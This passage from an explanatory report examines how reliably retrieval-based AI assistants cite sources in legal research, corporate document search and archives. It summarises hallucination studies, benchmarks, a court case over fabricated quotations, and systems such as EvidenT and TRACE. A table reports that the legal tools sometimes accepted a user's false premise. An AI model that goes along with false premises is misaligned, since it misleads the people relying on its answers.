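The first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which critics considered an unfair match. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI*, the researchers responded by adding Westlaw's more comparable tool, which made Thomson Reuters look worse. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests found a lower hallucination rate. It also quotes a critic who complained that the vendors relied on unpublished data.

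Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and acknowledge that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The age of the tools is now a bigger limitation, because the researchers tested them in spring 2024 and both companies have since released new products. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to what lawyers use today.

Newer results are better, though they cover other products. In *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to three specialised tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of each other. Decoder.ca's *Alexi Validated as Legal AI Leader in Global Report* (2025) gives an accuracy of 80% for Alexi, one of the specialised tools, and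 71% for the lawyers. The products had more trouble with questions that span several jurisdictions or require specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

The published scores may overstate the industry's performance. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public.

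A 2026 court case shows that CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product than the tools tested in 2024, can make the same kinds of error, though one case can't establish how often. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, which his office acquired in August 2025. The briefs cited real authorities, but three of the quotations did not appear in those authorities. The main brief also said the court had reversed a sentencing increase in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer conceded that the software had produced the quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

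### Citations that exist and citations that support a claim

The citations in those briefs would pass a check that the cases exist, but a reader needs more than that. Suppose the expenses assistant answers, "You can claim €180 a night for a hotel, including breakfast", and links to the 2026 policy. The citation could fail at any of five points.

| What a good citation requires | How this one could fail |
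|---|---|
| The source exists | the link leads nowhere |
| The system retrieved the source | the policy is real, but the model never received it |
| The source contains the relevant text | the policy doesn't mention breakfast |
| The text supports the claim | the policy excludes breakfast from the €180 |
| The text applies to the question | the policy covers employees, and the person asking is a contractor |

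Software can easily check the first two points, and can check the third if the system keeps the exact text it relied on. Checking the last two requires a person or a capable model to interpret the source. LexisNexis's promise covered little more than the first. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it cited a real case by a different judge. In another answer, it presented a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the case that had overruled that rule.

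An answer may also leave out its weakest source. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader lost the one clue that the rule was doubtful. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to red-flagged cases after the model had already used their text. If they are right, Westlaw had already flagged the overruled cases, but the tool used the flags to filter citations instead of search results.

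#### A month-long pilot at Bloomberg

*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in a month-long pilot of an assistant that drew on company documents at Bloomberg, the financial information company. Its 55 users, in areas such as operations, legal and support, asked about 4,000 questions. Some answers contained plausible links to pages that the search had not returned. Others cited a real document that did not contain the text behind the claim, which the researchers call citation drift. Even when the document was right, users could struggle to find the relevant lines in a long page.

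Their remedy, EvidenT, checks the evidence before the model writes the answer. A model first copies out relevant passages word for word. Software then compares each copied passage *p* with the document *d* it supposedly came from:

overlap(*p*, *d*) = share of the five-word sequences in *p* that also occur in *d*

The software keeps a passage if the overlap is above 0.7, and trims it to the matching part if the overlap is lower. If nothing matches, it looks for the text in the other retrieved documents, then corrects the link if it finds the text and drops the passage if it doesn't. It then calls the model a second time to write the answer from what remains.

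Kabra and colleagues compared this with two ways of simply instructing the model, on about 500 questions from the pilot. In each cell, the first figure is for a small Llama model and the second for a larger one.

| Method | Cited a document that experts had marked as sufficient | Cited a link that the search had not returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for citations | 52%, 73% | 31%, 18% |
| Ask for a citation after every sentence | 47%, 71% | 54%, 23% |
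| EvidenT | 77%, 93% | 0%, 0% |

Demanding more citations produced more invented ones, so an answer full of links is not necessarily better supported. EvidenT eliminated links from outside the search results, but its check compares words, not meanings. A 25-word passage has 21 five-word sequences, and one wrong word in the middle spoils only five of them. The overlap is then 16/21, or 0.76, so a passage with €180 miscopied as €150 could still pass. Models rarely make such copying mistakes. It is more likely that the second call to the model misinterprets a passage that the first call copied perfectly. An exact quotation from the superseded 2023 policy would also pass.

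### Archives that answer questions

InterPARES wrote its requirements for archives, some of which now offer AI assistants for their own holdings. The European Parliament's Archibot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, answers questions using the Parliament's digitised documents and cites them. The National Library of Luxembourg has a similar tool, and the US National Archives has piloted one.

Finn and Khosrowi object to how these tools combine finding documents with interpreting them. Archibot's page invites users to enter a search or a question, and one suggested question was "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" The Parliament announced on its website that its archives "now speak directly to citizens". In a staff demonstration at the US National Archives, the assistant called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some of the archivists.

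One philosophical argument is that software cannot simply extract facts about the past from a document. An official wrote the document for a purpose, an institution decided to keep it, and someone later chose it for digitisation. Each choice affects what the document can show. Historians therefore examine how a collection came about, decide which sources to use and why, and compare conflicting accounts. An AI assistant goes straight from a few passages to a finished paragraph, so its readers may mistake one interpretation for the record itself. The catalogue may still preserve the archival bond (a document's links to other records of the same activity) without those readers seeing it.

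Archibot's answer about the treaty, for instance, could match every document it cites and still give mainly the Parliament's view of an agreement that national governments negotiated. None of the nine trust conditions would prevent this. Condition 7, retained context, lets readers investigate further, but they may not realise they need to.

Finn and Khosrowi analyse how institutions present the tools and do not measure how many users are misled. People also misread sources long before chatbots existed. Finn and Khosrowi acknowledge that some answers include a warning about bias in the documents or a note that they draw only on those documents. But these disclaimers may not help much, since someone who knows nothing about a subject cannot tell which part of an answer to doubt.

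#### The case for wider access

An archive that few people can search also fails its users. Keyword search works only for people who know the words used in the documents, and spelling and terminology change over the centuries. Finn and Khosrowi themselves value the assistants as finding aids that can bring together documents with a common theme but no shared keyword or catalogue tag.

Better search matters particularly for art that the Nazis looted. The Getty Provenance Index includes German auction catalogue records that help researchers trace stolen works, but its ordinary search often requires details such as the artist or sale date. Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built in *Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches*. It accepts descriptions in several languages, and a search for "Porträt" also finds entries that use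 other German words for a portrait. The paper connects this work to the 1998 Washington Principles, which call for open archives to help reach fair solutions for looted art.

Their prototype summarises possible matches and links them to the scanned catalogues, so an expert can check each one. This largely avoids Finn and Khosrowi's objection, which concerns tools that both find the sources and write the history.

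### Scanned collections

A search of old scanned documents can find only the text that software managed to read from the scans. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of six recognition systems with hand transcriptions of 94 snippets from Swiss newspapers published between 1762 and 2001. The systems got 2.9% to 10.9% of characters wrong. Because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong, 12% to 53% of words were wrong, and a keyword search would miss them.

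Language models can correct many of these errors. The best combination reduced the share of wrong words to 4.9%. But a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, increased one system's character errors from 3.7% to 4.8%, because it tended to add text instead of repairing it. Such additions seriously violate condition 6, faithful reproduction, because a fluent wrong name looks like part of the original, whereas readers can see that a garbled one is an error.

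The researchers then used 384 questions to search 500,000 newspaper segments, with and without correction. The table gives scores out of 100 for searches that returned ten segments. Ranking quality measures how close to the top the relevant segments ranked.

| Search method | Ranking quality, raw text | Ranking quality, corrected | Answer score, raw text | Answer score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
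| Keywords and vectors | 74.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| Keywords and vectors, with a reranker | 84.9 | 87.1 | 63.6 | 65.9 |

Correcting the raw text improved the answers slightly, but without a reranker it made the ranking worse. Adding the reranker improved the ranking much more than correction did. The raw text came from one of the better recognition systems, so correction might help more with poorer text. A language model graded the answers, and differences of two points are close to the margin of error.

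#### Returning sources before answers

Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, built a system that returns a ranked list of documents and leaves the writing to the historian. (This TRACE is unrelated to the poisoning defence of the same name.) They argue that finding sources is part of historical scholarship, so historians must be able to inspect the search. Tests that grade only the final answer can miss poor searching, because the model may know the answer from training.

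TRACE divides a question into parts and searches for each in parliamentary debates or newspapers. A language model accepts, rejects or sets aside each passage, and the system records a short reason for every document it accepts. On 1,752 questions about French documents from 1887, its top ten results contained 85.6% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 73.4% for vector search and 64.3% for keyword search.

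Bian and colleagues also worked out why the system missed the others:

| What happened to the missed document | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| The search found it, but the model judged it irrelevant | 36.8% |
| No search found it | 36.5% |
| The model accepted it, but ranked it below tenth place | 17.4% |
| The model set it aside as uncertain and did not accept it later | 9.3% |

In nearly two-thirds of the misses, the system found the document but didn't use it properly. Users couldn't see these decisions if the assistant gave only an answer.

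A list takes more work to read, and only about two in five of the documents TRACE accepted had been marked as relevant. Since March 2026, 24 researchers have had access to the prototype and have run several hundred queries on it. Bian and colleagues have not yet tested whether the recorded reasons save those researchers time or increase their trust.

### Tracing an error to its origin

An answer can be wrong even when the corpus contains a correct, current document. If the retriever didn't return that document, the error arose in finding it. If the retriever returned it but the passage given to the model lost something that mattered, the error arose in reproducing the document. If the model received the right passage intact, the error arose in writing the answer.

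| Origin | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", a different concept | combining search methods, reranking |
| Reproduction | a misread surname in a scanned newspaper | better recognition, a link to the page image |
| Writing | Westlaw's tool attributed a company's announcement to the court that described it | a stronger model, checking each claim against its passage |

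Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by similar causes. An error could have several, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| A reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepting a user's false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The second cause could have any of the three origins. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines. The tool may have given the model an excerpt that lacked the key information, or the model may have failed to use it. The researchers could not tell which happened because they could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which parts the model received. An operator can find out by logging the exact passages the model receives.

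The origin of an error also determines where to spend money. Given its pattern of errors, Lexis+ AI needs better search first. Westlaw often retrieved documents that seemed relevant but that the model misread, so further work on the corpus would have prevented few of those errors.
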